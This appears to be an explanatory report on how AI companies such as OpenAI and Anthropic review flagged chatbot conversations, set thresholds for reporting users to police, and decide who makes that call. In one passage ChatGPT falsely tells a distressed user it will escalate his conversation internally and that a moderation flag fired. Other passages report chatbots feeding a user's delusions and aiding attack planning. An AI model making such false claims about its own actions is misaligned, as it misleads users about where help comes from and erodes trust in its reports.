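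Reviewers also make mistakes when they don't know a user's language or dialect well. In 2024, Mona Elswah of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, studied the moderation of North African Arabic by surveying users and interviewing moderators and others. She found that companies gave moderators posts in Arabic dialects they did not speak well. Such a moderator may recognise a slur from a list but is unlikely to be able to tell a local joke from a threat.

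These accounts document the pace of work, pay and distress, which workers can describe from experience, but contain much less about what happened to threats that moderators passed upward. A frontline contractor who escalates a post usually hands it to another team, often at another company, and may never learn the result. The accounts therefore support the claim that rushed reviewers make many mistakes, but not an estimate of how many real threats they missed.

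### The people who read chatbot conversations

OpenAI used some of the same workforce. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* summarises a Time investigation into Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for the company, many of whom reportedly earned less than $2 an hour. Workers said the material left them "mentally scarred". Sama, their employer, later began a pilot project to label images for OpenAI, including images of child sexual abuse and other material illegal in the United States.

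Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama cited concern over the content and legal issues, but employees heard that it feared more bad publicity after Time's reporting on its Facebook contract. The workers labelled content to train OpenAI's filtering software and did not review live cases. Any hurried or inconsistent labels could have affected what the software learned to filter out.

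More recent accounts come from contractors who read real conversations to improve the chatbots. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports on Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed Meta AI chats. Users sent names, phone numbers, selfies and explicit photos, and talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or partner. The contractors said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other clients. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it.

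The most detailed account concerns OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report by the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, and rate several possible responses. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Cox saw instruction guides, internal chat channels and real prompts, which makes this stronger evidence than interviews alone.

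Cox distinguishes this programme from OpenAI's safety review, but the two overlap because contractors are instructed in a guide to escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns". The programme is therefore an accidental second check, since a contractor may notice something the classifiers missed. The check is weak because the contractors' dashboard shows no username. Someone else would have to connect the prompt with an account before OpenAI could act, and Cox does not establish whether the company does this.

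Contractors on Microsoft's Copilot have an even narrower task: they see a user's request, the uploaded picture and two edited versions, and pick the better edit. Bot Mutiny, summarising another 404 Media report, says that many requests were sexual and that some contractors saw pro-anorexia content. One worker who described the job asked for anonymity because the rules forbade talking to the press.

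Agencies also audit this work closely. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools to do it, and that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors. This is consistent with Cox's figure of hundreds, since those contractors may not all work on ChatGPT prompts. Repetitive work makes using AI tempting, and a safety reviewer with a long queue might feel the same temptation.

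Only one of these accounts covers the OpenAI staff who read disturbing chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that is responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. If this account is accurate, OpenAI's main weakness at this stage is its limited capacity to review chats, and improving the written criteria would help only with the cases that someone reads.

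### Which pressures carry over

OpenAI's escalation staff probably don't face the same low pay and 30-second decisions. In its advertisement, OpenAI offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus equity and asks for at least five years' experience. That is more than six times the Phoenix salary, before adjusting for inflation. If the Journal is right that about a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge case, it also received far more attention than a Facebook post in a contractor's queue.

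It is less clear who does the first reading. OpenAI's phrase "trained personnel" could cover employees or contractors. Another OpenAI job advertisement, posted in 2025 for a role in trust and safety operations, asked for experience of "vendor management", meaning the supervision of outside firms. OpenAI may therefore outsource some work, but the advertisement does not show which tasks. If contractors do the first reading against a quota, the investigators above them can apply their skill only to the cases the contractors pass on.

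Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so even a very low rate of flags would produce a long queue for review. OpenAI reported over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. Outsiders can't work out how long a reviewer spends on a case without knowing the number of flags, reviews and reviewers.

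Like moderators, investigators work night and weekend shifts and are exposed to disturbing material, which the advertisement warns applicants about. A well-paid investigator probably has better support than a contractor in Nairobi, but also faces a kind of stress that most moderators did not. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive in charge of the investigators, told Bond that on any working day they could face a choice that stays with them for life. Unlike removing a post, which can be reversed the next day, sending the police to a home, or deciding not to, may cause harm that the investigator cannot undo.

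Language is likely to be a problem for AI companies too. ChatGPT users write in many languages, and a reviewer who relies on machine translation may miss the slang or irony that distinguishes a threat from a complaint. The EU makes the largest platforms disclose their moderators' language skills, but the AI companies do not mention their reviewers' language skills in their general descriptions of chatbot review.

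Outsourced moderators who speak out about their work risk losing their jobs, and the firms that employ them risk losing the client. In February 2026, workers at Sama described private footage they had reviewed from Meta's camera glasses. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with the firm, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Other contractors could easily conclude that Meta was retaliating, though the timing does not prove it. In-house investigators have more secure positions but also more to lose, including equity in the company whose decisions they might criticise.

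Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Marple now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, so he has a stake in the argument for outside regulation. But higher pay does not solve the problem he describes, and equity may make it worse.

### Where the process breaks down

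Companies have good reasons to remove identifying details before contractors read conversations, but reviewers can then miss important context. Google's *Chat AI Privacy Hub* says the company disconnects one product's chats from users' Google accounts before human reviewers see them. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information, and acknowledges that it can miss details or remove too much. Losing these details matters little when reviewers are helping to improve the chatbot. In a safety case, however, the name of a school or a former partner may distinguish a credible threat from an angry message.

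The removal is also uneven. Project Lily contractors sometimes see a summary of what the user has asked before, occasionally with the user's location. A contractor can therefore learn a lot about a user's life without being able to identify them, a combination that is bad for both privacy and safety.

A classifier that scores one message at a time will miss a plan that develops over weeks. Anthropic addresses this with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model condenses each interaction into a short summary and a model then reads the summaries together to look for patterns across the account. Anthropic found that telling the summarising model to watch for harms beyond its list led it to flag attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list did not explicitly cover. The company developed the method to monitor computer use, in which Claude operates a computer for the user,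 and also applies it to hacking. It has not said whether it uses the method for threats in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would respond more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This changes what the chatbot tells the user, but whether the same signs also send the case to a reviewer is a separate question. It matters because a more cautious chatbot doesn't reduce the danger if no one is alerted.

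In 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations in which ChatGPT persuaded him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages. Because he did this analysis afterwards, it shows that the tools could detect the problem but not that a flag reached anyone at the time.

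When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was going to "escalate this conversation internally" for review by OpenAI. It also claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. Adler calls these false promises. A user who believes them may not look for a working reporting form, which is one of the few ways a person, rather than software, can bring a case to the company.

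A lawsuit against Google raises the same problem in a case involving violence. Jonathan Gavalas killed himself in October 2025 after long conversations with Gemini that, according to his father's complaint, included plans for a "mass-casualty event" near Miami's airport. The suit alleges that "no escalation controls were activated, and no human ever intervened" (Fortune, 2026). Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that it was reviewing the claims, that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

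According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint also mentions 38 "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence. That seems to contradict the allegation that no detection was triggered, unless Google's software recorded the flags without sending them to a reviewer. Fortune reports that the family's lawyer said it was not clear whether reviewers received the most alarming conversations. In its reply, Google described what Gemini told the user but did not say whether reviewers received those conversations. A hotline message is a reasonable response to someone in distress, but it does not warn people at an airport.

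**Returning users.** If a banned user opens a new account and the company doesn't connect it with the old one, reviewers won't see the history that would make the next conversation look alarming. OpenAI failed to connect the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account with the first. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone may therefore make reviewers' later work harder.

**Incentives to close cases.** Closing a case is easier for a reviewer than escalating it, which creates work for colleagues and has to be justified. Companies also learn about wrongful bans much more often than wrongly closed cases, because banned users complain and nobody appeals against a wrongly closed case. Anthropic received about 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 and reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the appeals.

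A company could correct for this by having experienced investigators re-read a random sample of closed cases without seeing the original decision. OpenAI's analysts do conduct quality reviews, but the stated purpose is to improve consistency across teams, and reviewers can be consistent while all wrongly closing the same kind of dangerous case.

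## When a company tells the police

OpenAI's staff refer an escalated case to the police only if they decide it meets the company's referral threshold. OpenAI has loosened the criteria behind that threshold, and most of its competitors publish less about theirs.

### The wording of the test

In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it tells the police about cases with an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

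"Imminent" normally means about to happen, but OpenAI doesn't define it in hours or days. A reviewer who takes it to mean "today" would close the case of someone preparing an attack for next month. OpenAI did report the Florida man who said in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, which suggests that the danger need not be only hours away. The word fits planned attacks badly because some attackers prepare for months, and the police have the most time to step in early in that period, before the violence is imminent.

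A "credible" threat is one that the user means and could carry out. Reviewers have to judge both from text. They cannot see whether a user who claims to have bought a rifle owns one, so they probably rely on how detailed and consistent the messages are. A novelist working on a story can also write detailed, consistent messages.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The 2026 sentence replaces "threat" with "risk" and drops "serious physical" and "may". An assessor can judge that someone poses a risk even if that person has not threatened anyone. Read literally, the new sentence therefore commits OpenAI to reporting a wider range of cases. But OpenAI has not explained the change, and its spokeswoman was still using the phrase "serious physical harm" in February 2026,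 so the company may only have shortened the sentence.

The phrase "to others" leaves out users who are a danger only to themselves, but in practice they are hard to tell apart from users who may also harm other people. The *Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), a US government study of 37 school attacks, found that 78% of the attackers had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Nearly all suicidal people harm nobody else, so this is no reason to report them to the police. But a reviewer who labels a conversation as self-harm and looks no further may overlook a danger to other people.

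### The revision OpenAI described in February 2026

In her letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence may be imminent. OpenAI never published the earlier protocol, but her explanation implies that reviewers had looked for those three details and tended to close cases that lacked them.

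Suppose a user writes for a week about how much he hates his old school, asks how quickly police reached earlier shootings, and adds that everyone will understand soon. He never mentions a weapon or a date. A reviewer with a checklist would find at most a target, and would probably ban the account and close the case. Under the revised criteria, the reviewer could treat the whole pattern as evidence and refer the case to the police.

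OpenAI's revised policy changes what counts as evidence but still requires harm to be imminent. If the user gives no date, a reviewer must infer the timing from other signs, such as a recent purchase or a goodbye. Most content reviewers lack the expertise to do this, which is presumably why mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI has not explained who picks those cases, whether the experts' advice is binding, or how fast they respond at night.

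With flexible criteria, two reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same conversation and both claim to have followed the rules, which makes it harder for an outsider to show that either was wrong. A strict checklist is easier to audit, though it misses more cases.

The decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account, which O'Leary said OpenAI would now refer, is the only public example of a decision the revision would change, though there could be others. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced in March 2026 that Sam Altman had agreed to re-examine previously flagged cases under the new standards and report any that met them to the Canadian police. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. OpenAI has not published the number of old cases that now qualify, which would be the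 best available measure of how far the threshold moved.

OpenAI has also added steps for cases that don't warrant a police referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The alert brings in someone who knows the teenager, without involving the police. Ending a chat doesn't alert anyone, and the user can continue on another service.

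### What other companies publish

OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police is easy to miss. The May version of the company's standing page on enforcement, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), listed warnings, account restrictions and several other measures, but not referral to the police.

Anthropic does not publish a threshold for referring users to the police. Its privacy policy changed in July 2026, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, has put the two versions side by side. Anthropic may now share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The power to report users was not new, because the earlier version already allowed disclosure to protect "the health and safety of you or any other person". In its summary of the changes, *Updates to our Privacy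 Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it had "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties", but did not mention the police.

The clause allows Anthropic to report a user but doesn't require it to. It doesn't require a threat to be imminent, and it covers threats to property, which the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act does not. If the act covers chatbots, Anthropic would need another exception, such as the user's consent, to hand over a conversation because of a threat to property alone.

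On paper, Anthropic has more freedom to volunteer a conversation to the police than to hand one over when they ask. When a government requests user data, the company promises to disclose it only in response to valid legal process, except in an emergency that may result in "imminent physical harm or death".

Anthropic's conduct gives only a rough idea of its actual threshold. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the user threatened the company's chief executive on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson told a local newspaper that the process had worked as intended. More than three days is a long time to wait if Anthropic thought the attack was imminent. The delay may have come from the software, the review queue or the final decision, and without a published standard nobody outside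 the company can tell whether it was a failure.

Google's general descriptions of enforcement contain no referral threshold either. Social media companies have used similar language for years. Under its rules on violence and incitement, Meta works with the police when it believes there is a "genuine risk of physical harm or direct threats to public safety". TikTok's community guidelines have referred to specific, credible and imminent threats to life or of serious injury. Meta's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also includes a broad permission like Anthropic's.

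| Company and document | Danger that qualifies | Must it be imminent? | Does it cover danger to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, community safety statement | Harm to others | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, privacy policy | Serious harm to a person or property | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, policy on government requests | Physical harm or death | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, rules on violence | Physical harm or threats to public safety | Not stated | Not stated |
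| TikTok, community guidelines | Death or serious injury | Yes | Not excluded |

OpenAI's test is the narrowest in the table on whose safety counts, but it is also the only one from an AI company that describes when the company will report a user on its own initiative. So Anthropic's test could be stricter or looser than OpenAI's.

### How threat assessors judge danger

Police forces, schools and employers use threat assessment to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Its central principle is that making a threat is different from posing one. The Safe School Initiative studied 37 school attacks and found that only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly beforehand. But in 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack.

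These findings support OpenAI's decision to stop expecting users to state a target, means and time before it contacts the police. They also suggest that attackers may now tell a chatbot what they used to tell their friends. But the study, which found that most attackers had told someone beforehand, looked only at people who had carried out attacks, so it can't show how many people say similar things and never attack anyone.

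*The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) proposed eight patterns that may signal rising risk: research or preparation for an attack, a growing fixation on a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers, a first act of violence unrelated to the target, a burst of activity related to the target, telling a third party about the plan, signs of desperation, and a direct threat. Chat logs are probably good evidence of fixation, identification and research, but they are much worse evidence of anything the user does offline.

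Most threats come to nothing. *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell and colleagues, 2004) followed 188 threats in Virginia schools, and staff resolved about 70% of them as "transient", meaning jokes or anger that soon passed. Threats to kill can still be a sign of danger. *Threats to kill* (Warren and colleagues, 2008) tracked 613 people convicted of making such threats in the Australian state of Victoria. Within ten years, 3% had committed homicide and 44% had a further conviction for violence. These people had been prosecuted for their threats, so the rates among chatbot users who write something similar are likely to be much lower.

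Threat assessors also have options that a company lacks. They can interview the person, talk to relatives, arrange treatment and check again a month later. An AI company has the text of the conversations and a few possible responses. If it closes the account, it can no longer see how the person's thinking develops.

### How many referrals would be right

When attackers are very rare, most alarms can be false even if the software is accurate and the reviewers are careful. The figures in the following example are assumptions to show how the calculation works, not estimates for any company.

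Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The company's software flags 99% of the planners, or 990 people. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, but that is about a million people. Reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, so the company refers 891 planners and about 10,000 other people to the police. Roughly 8% of the people it refers are planning an attack. It also misses 109 planners, 10 whom the software didn't flag and 99 whom the reviewers dismissed.

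Odds give the same result. Before any screening, the odds that a given user is a planner are about 1 to 1,000,000. The software is 990 times as likely to flag a planner as another user (99% divided by 0.1%), and reviewers are 90 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one. Multiplying the three gives odds of about 0.089 to 1, or a probability of about 8%. A referred user is about 82,000 times as likely to be a planner as a random user, but most referrals are still wrong.

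| Assumption changed | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 891 | 10,000 | 8% | 109 |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% | 891 | 1,000 | 47% | 109 |
| Software wrongly flags 1% | 891 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 109 |
| Software catches only half the planners | 450 | 10,000 | 4% | 550 |
| 10,000 users are planning attacks | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% | 1,090 |
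| 100 users are planning attacks | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 11 |
| Lower bar: reviewers keep 99% of true flags and 5% of false | 980 | 50,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Higher bar: reviewers keep 50% of true flags and 0.1% of false | 495 | 1,000 | 33% | 505 |

Cutting false flags greatly improves the share of referrals that are right, while catching more planners barely improves it because the software already catches nearly all of them. In the rows that change the bar, the lower bar finds 89 more planners than under the original assumptions, but it also refers 40,000 more people who were planning nothing to the police, or about 450 for each extra planner. The higher bar spares 9,000 such people from referral but misses another 396 planners, or about 23 people spared for each planner missed.

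Two of the example's assumptions are probably too optimistic. It assumes that the software and the reviewers make independent mistakes, but a short story realistic enough to fool a classifier may fool a person too. It also assumes that each user has only one chance of being falsely flagged. If the 0.1% applied to each conversation and every user had a hundred conversations, there would be about a hundred million false flags, and fewer than one referral in a thousand would be right.

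Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or around 800 a year at that pace, compared with nearly 11,000 in the example. OpenAI may have much better software, far stricter reviewers or fewer dangerous users than the example assumes, so its referrals could be right much more often than 8% of the time. But if 1,000 ChatGPT users were planning attacks in a year, 800 referrals would miss at least 200 of them even if every referral was right.

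Published error rates are of limited help. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, up from 3% a year earlier. These bans covered every kind of violation, and most banned users did not appeal, so the figures show that Anthropic makes enforcement mistakes but not how often it misjudges a threat.

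School monitoring software offers a closer comparison. In August 2025 the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 alerts that the company Gaggle sent the Lawrence, Kansas, school district over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. That is a better record than in the example, but Gaggle looks for many problems that are more common than planned attacks, such as signs of self-harm.

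A false alarm in the example is someone who was not planning an attack, but that person may still need help or have committed a crime by making the threat. It's also not obvious that 8% is too low. If the police could prevent a massacre with twelve tactful visits, many people would accept the eleven unnecessary ones. The argument over the threshold is largely about whether the visits would be tactful and would prevent attacks.

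### The case for a lower bar

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the strongest evidence for a lower bar for telling the police, but other attackers have used chatbots too. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* mentions the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. It also describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025.

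The Finnish case is a good argument against requiring a threat to be imminent before a company reports it. For most of those months the attack was not about to happen, so a company that applied this rule strictly might have had nothing to report until very late. A lower threshold would let it report while a parent or school could still change the outcome. It is less clear whether the company would have recognised the danger, because the published summary does not describe what its systems detected.

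OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports as support. Rijo describes one of these reports, about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the report to the FBI in the Florida murder-threat case "plausibly prevented harm".

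The evidence doesn't support a word much stronger than "plausibly," because when the police step in, nobody finds out what the person would have done otherwise. These cases also met the existing threshold, so they are evidence that referrals can be useful, but not that OpenAI should make more of them. Evidence for a lower threshold would have to come from cases that companies closed without a referral and that later ended in violence, of which Tumbler Ridge is the clearest so far.

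Supporters of a lower bar can still argue that missing a real threat is worse than reporting a harmless user, because a person wrongly reported to the police can usually recover, while a missed threat can end in a child's murder. Prosecutors have added to the pressure on companies. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for its chatbot's exchanges with the gunman who attacked Florida State University in 2025. The investigation covers more than reporting, but a company facing criminal charges over a user's chats has an obvious reason to report more of them.

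### The case for a higher bar

In an August 2025 investigation, the Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates. School monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. An AI company that reports a teenager to the police can't control whether they talk to the teenager or make an arrest.

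Adults can face similar consequences for a few words. In December 2024, Coast Reporter published a story about a Florida woman who, on a phone call with her insurer, repeated words linked to the murder of an insurance executive. She told officers that she owned no guns and had used the words because they were in the news. Police charged her with threatening to conduct an act of terrorism, and she was held in jail without bail. No AI company was involved, and unlike someone who types the same words to a chatbot in private, she said them to a person who could feel threatened.

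People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they expect the company to call the police. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. Laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims are a closer parallel. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states over time and estimated that these laws raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients.

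That estimate should carry limited weight, since homicide rates vary between states for many reasons and a chatbot is not a therapist. Still, it shows how a lower bar for reporting could backfire by driving users to models that run on home computers, where no company can review their conversations. The company would then lose the chance to talk them down or point them to a crisis line. The users most likely to leave are those who know they have something to hide, so false alarms might make up an even larger share of the remaining referrals.

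Fiction is the most common innocent explanation for violent text, and OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. If the threshold for telling the police were lower, reviewers would refer more cases in which they can't tell why a user is writing about violence. A blanket exemption for fiction would be just as bad, because anyone planning an attack could claim to be writing a novel.

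The broadest objection to a lower threshold for reporting is that a private conversation with a chatbot is closer to thinking than to speaking. People use it to test ideas they would never act on and to say things they would be ashamed to tell a friend. A company that reports such thoughts to the state on slight suspicion is conducting surveillance that the police could not carry out without a warrant. This objection is stronger for the ambiguous cases that a lower threshold would add than for cases where someone has named a victim and bought a weapon.

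### Transparency instead of compulsory reporting

Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that governments should make companies disclose how they decide whether to report users before forcing them to report more. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but he thinks OpenAI should be judged on its process and on whether it followed it. He was struck that Solomon had to summon executives to a meeting just to learn what their safety policies were.

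He proposes requiring companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case beyond a flag or a ban and, once a year, their total numbers of disclosures to the police. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, governments could then develop uniform ones for all online intermediaries. He opposes starting with a lower, compulsory threshold, because the same logic would extend to email, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write.

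Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that he doesn't see chatbots as significantly different. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, replied that chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive", which makes them dangerous in the wrong hands. Mac is right that an email service does not answer its users or encourage them. However, this supports regulating chatbots' responses more than it supports reporting what users write.

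A more direct reply is that AI companies already monitor these conversations. Geist's comparison is an effective argument against a law that would introduce monitoring, but OpenAI had already flagged, read and discussed the Tumbler Ridge messages. Most of the intrusion on the user's privacy had taken place before the company decided whether to tell anyone. A duty to report only what reviewers have already found would be narrower than the one Geist fears, although it could tempt companies to look less carefully to have less to report.

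Transparency alone would not have changed the June 2025 decision either. If OpenAI had published its old criteria, its reviewers could have followed them and still closed the case. Publishing them might have helped earlier, because threat assessors could have objected that attackers often don't state a target, means and time. Experts would need more detail than a phrase like "imminent and credible risk" to offer much criticism, but an attacker could use a precise checklist to avoid detection.

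## Who makes the final decision

Two people can read the same conversation, apply the same threshold and disagree about whether to call the police, so it matters who makes the final decision. OpenAI has never said publicly who does. In April 2026 it wrote only that "we notify law enforcement" when a case meets its threshold. The other large AI companies have disclosed even less.

### Who can have a say

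Seven groups could plausibly take part in the decision. OpenAI has not confirmed that all of them have a role, so the table describes each group's usual work.

| Who | What they know best | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | The conversation, the account's history and similar cases | Their peace of mind, if someone dies after they close a case |
| Operations staff | The queue, and how colleagues decided earlier cases | Speed and consistency |
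| Product policy staff | What the company's rules are meant to cover | Rules that users accept as fair |
| Lawyers | Disclosure law and the company's exposure | Lawsuits from users or victims |
| Outside experts | How violent people behave before an attack | Their reputation, and perhaps a contract |
| Public affairs staff | Governments, police contacts and the press | The company's standing with all three |
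| Chief executive | The whole business | Any of the above |

The best argument for letting investigators decide is that they know the most about an individual case. But OpenAI's investigators have not mainly been specialists in violence. At an OpenAI event, two members of its Intelligence and Investigations (I2) team described how they find covert influence operations linked to China. Earlier in 2025 the team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

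One of the Tumbler Ridge complaints, as quoted by Bond, calls the people who wanted to contact the Canadian police "trained threat-assessment professionals". Some of them may have been, but experience of tracing a propaganda network is poor preparation for judging whether an angry teenager will attack a school. The executives above them weren't necessarily any better placed to judge.

In 2025, company lawyers had reason to be cautious about reporting users, because users could sue over an improper disclosure, while no settled law made the company liable for failing to report. Dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge have since made failing to report look costly too. Because the lawyers' advice depends partly on who is suing, they might now argue for more referrals.

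Outside experts have the least to gain from either reporting or not reporting a user, and they probably know more than the other possible decision-makers about how attacks develop. But they see only the cases the company chooses to show them. The chief executive can settle any disagreement but will usually know the case only from a summary, which gives whoever writes it a lot of influence over the decision.

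### OpenAI's reporting lines

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and former general counsel, oversees both its investigators and its lawyers. He told Bond that these teams "work hard to define standards and processes" for reporting users and apply those standards to difficult cases, but he did not explain what happens when the teams disagree. OpenAI has not confirmed that Kwon settles such disagreements, though as head of both teams he is the obvious person to do so.

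This arrangement lets one executive hear both the case for calling the police and the legal risks, and decide quickly without involving the rest of the company. The drawback is that an investigator who loses an argument with the lawyers has to appeal to the lawyers' own boss.

Reviewers seem to have more authority to ban users than to report them. The small team that OpenAI described in August 2025 could ban accounts itself. In *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, Gizmodo interpreted the company's statement to mean that a reviewer who finds an imminent threat can also report it to the police, but OpenAI's phrase "may refer" doesn't specify who decides. According to The Decoder, management made that decision in the Tumbler Ridge case.

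If reviewers can ban a user themselves but need someone else's agreement to make a referral, the easiest way to deal with a troubling case is to ban the user without making one. Cases can end that way even if nobody believes a ban is enough.

The role of public affairs is the most disputed part of the arrangement. The plaintiffs claim that Chris Lehane's team vetoed the Tumbler Ridge referral, and Kwon denies it. Policy staff did have to answer for the decision afterwards, as O'Leary did in the letter to Canadian ministers that The Logic quotes. Policy staff routinely write to ministers, so the letter is not evidence of a veto, but people who have to defend decisions in public have a reason to want a say in them.

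### The meeting in summer 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported in early May 2026 that staff from several OpenAI departments met in the summer of 2025 to set criteria for contacting the police, using about ten cases. Investigators pressed for more referrals, while lawyers and Sam Altman warned against over-enforcement. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of the Journal's article, reports that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year at the time and that the legal team argued for users' privacy.

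The Journal's account is plausible because the position it reports for each group fits that group's job. It also fits Kwon's later statement that investigators and lawyers define the standards together. But OpenAI has published no record of the meeting, and a few reported sentences are not enough to establish how strongly anyone felt or what they agreed on.

The worry about over-enforcement was reasonable. According to Edelson PC, which is suing OpenAI, the company told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Armed police can also cause worse harm than distress. It is unclear whether anyone at the meeting had evidence about how often referrals went wrong. OpenAI made 15 to 30 referrals a year, few enough that it could have called the police forces involved and asked what happened.

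Working through real cases is a sensible way to set criteria, since people who agree on a phrase such as "credible risk" often disagree about an example. Ten cases is too few, though, because just five yes-or-no features (a target, a means, a time, a user who is a minor, and a fictional framing) produce 32 combinations. The exercise is also more informative if each department writes down its answer before the discussion, because people tend to agree with the most senior person in the room.

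Altman's reported presence matters for that reason. Helping to set a threshold is a normal part of a chief executive's job. It differs from approving the outcome of a particular case, which the plaintiffs allege Altman did over Tumbler Ridge. But he could also have influenced cases he never saw, because an investigator who has heard the chief executive warn against too many referrals will probably remember it when preparing the next recommendation.

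By the third quarter of 2026, referrals had risen to a pace of about 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, so some of the increase could come from a change in what the company counts.

If the counts are comparable, OpenAI's referrals have grown from one or two a month to more than two a day. An executive could easily have read every case at the earlier rate, but OpenAI presumably also considers many cases that it doesn't refer. Either more junior staff now make most of the decisions, or senior staff approve them after a brief look. Criticism of the 2025 arrangement may no longer describe how OpenAI handles routine cases, though executives could still be deciding the difficult ones.

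### Other AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have not said publicly who makes the final decision. They describe enforcement in general terms and don't identify who has the authority to decide whether to refer a user to the police.

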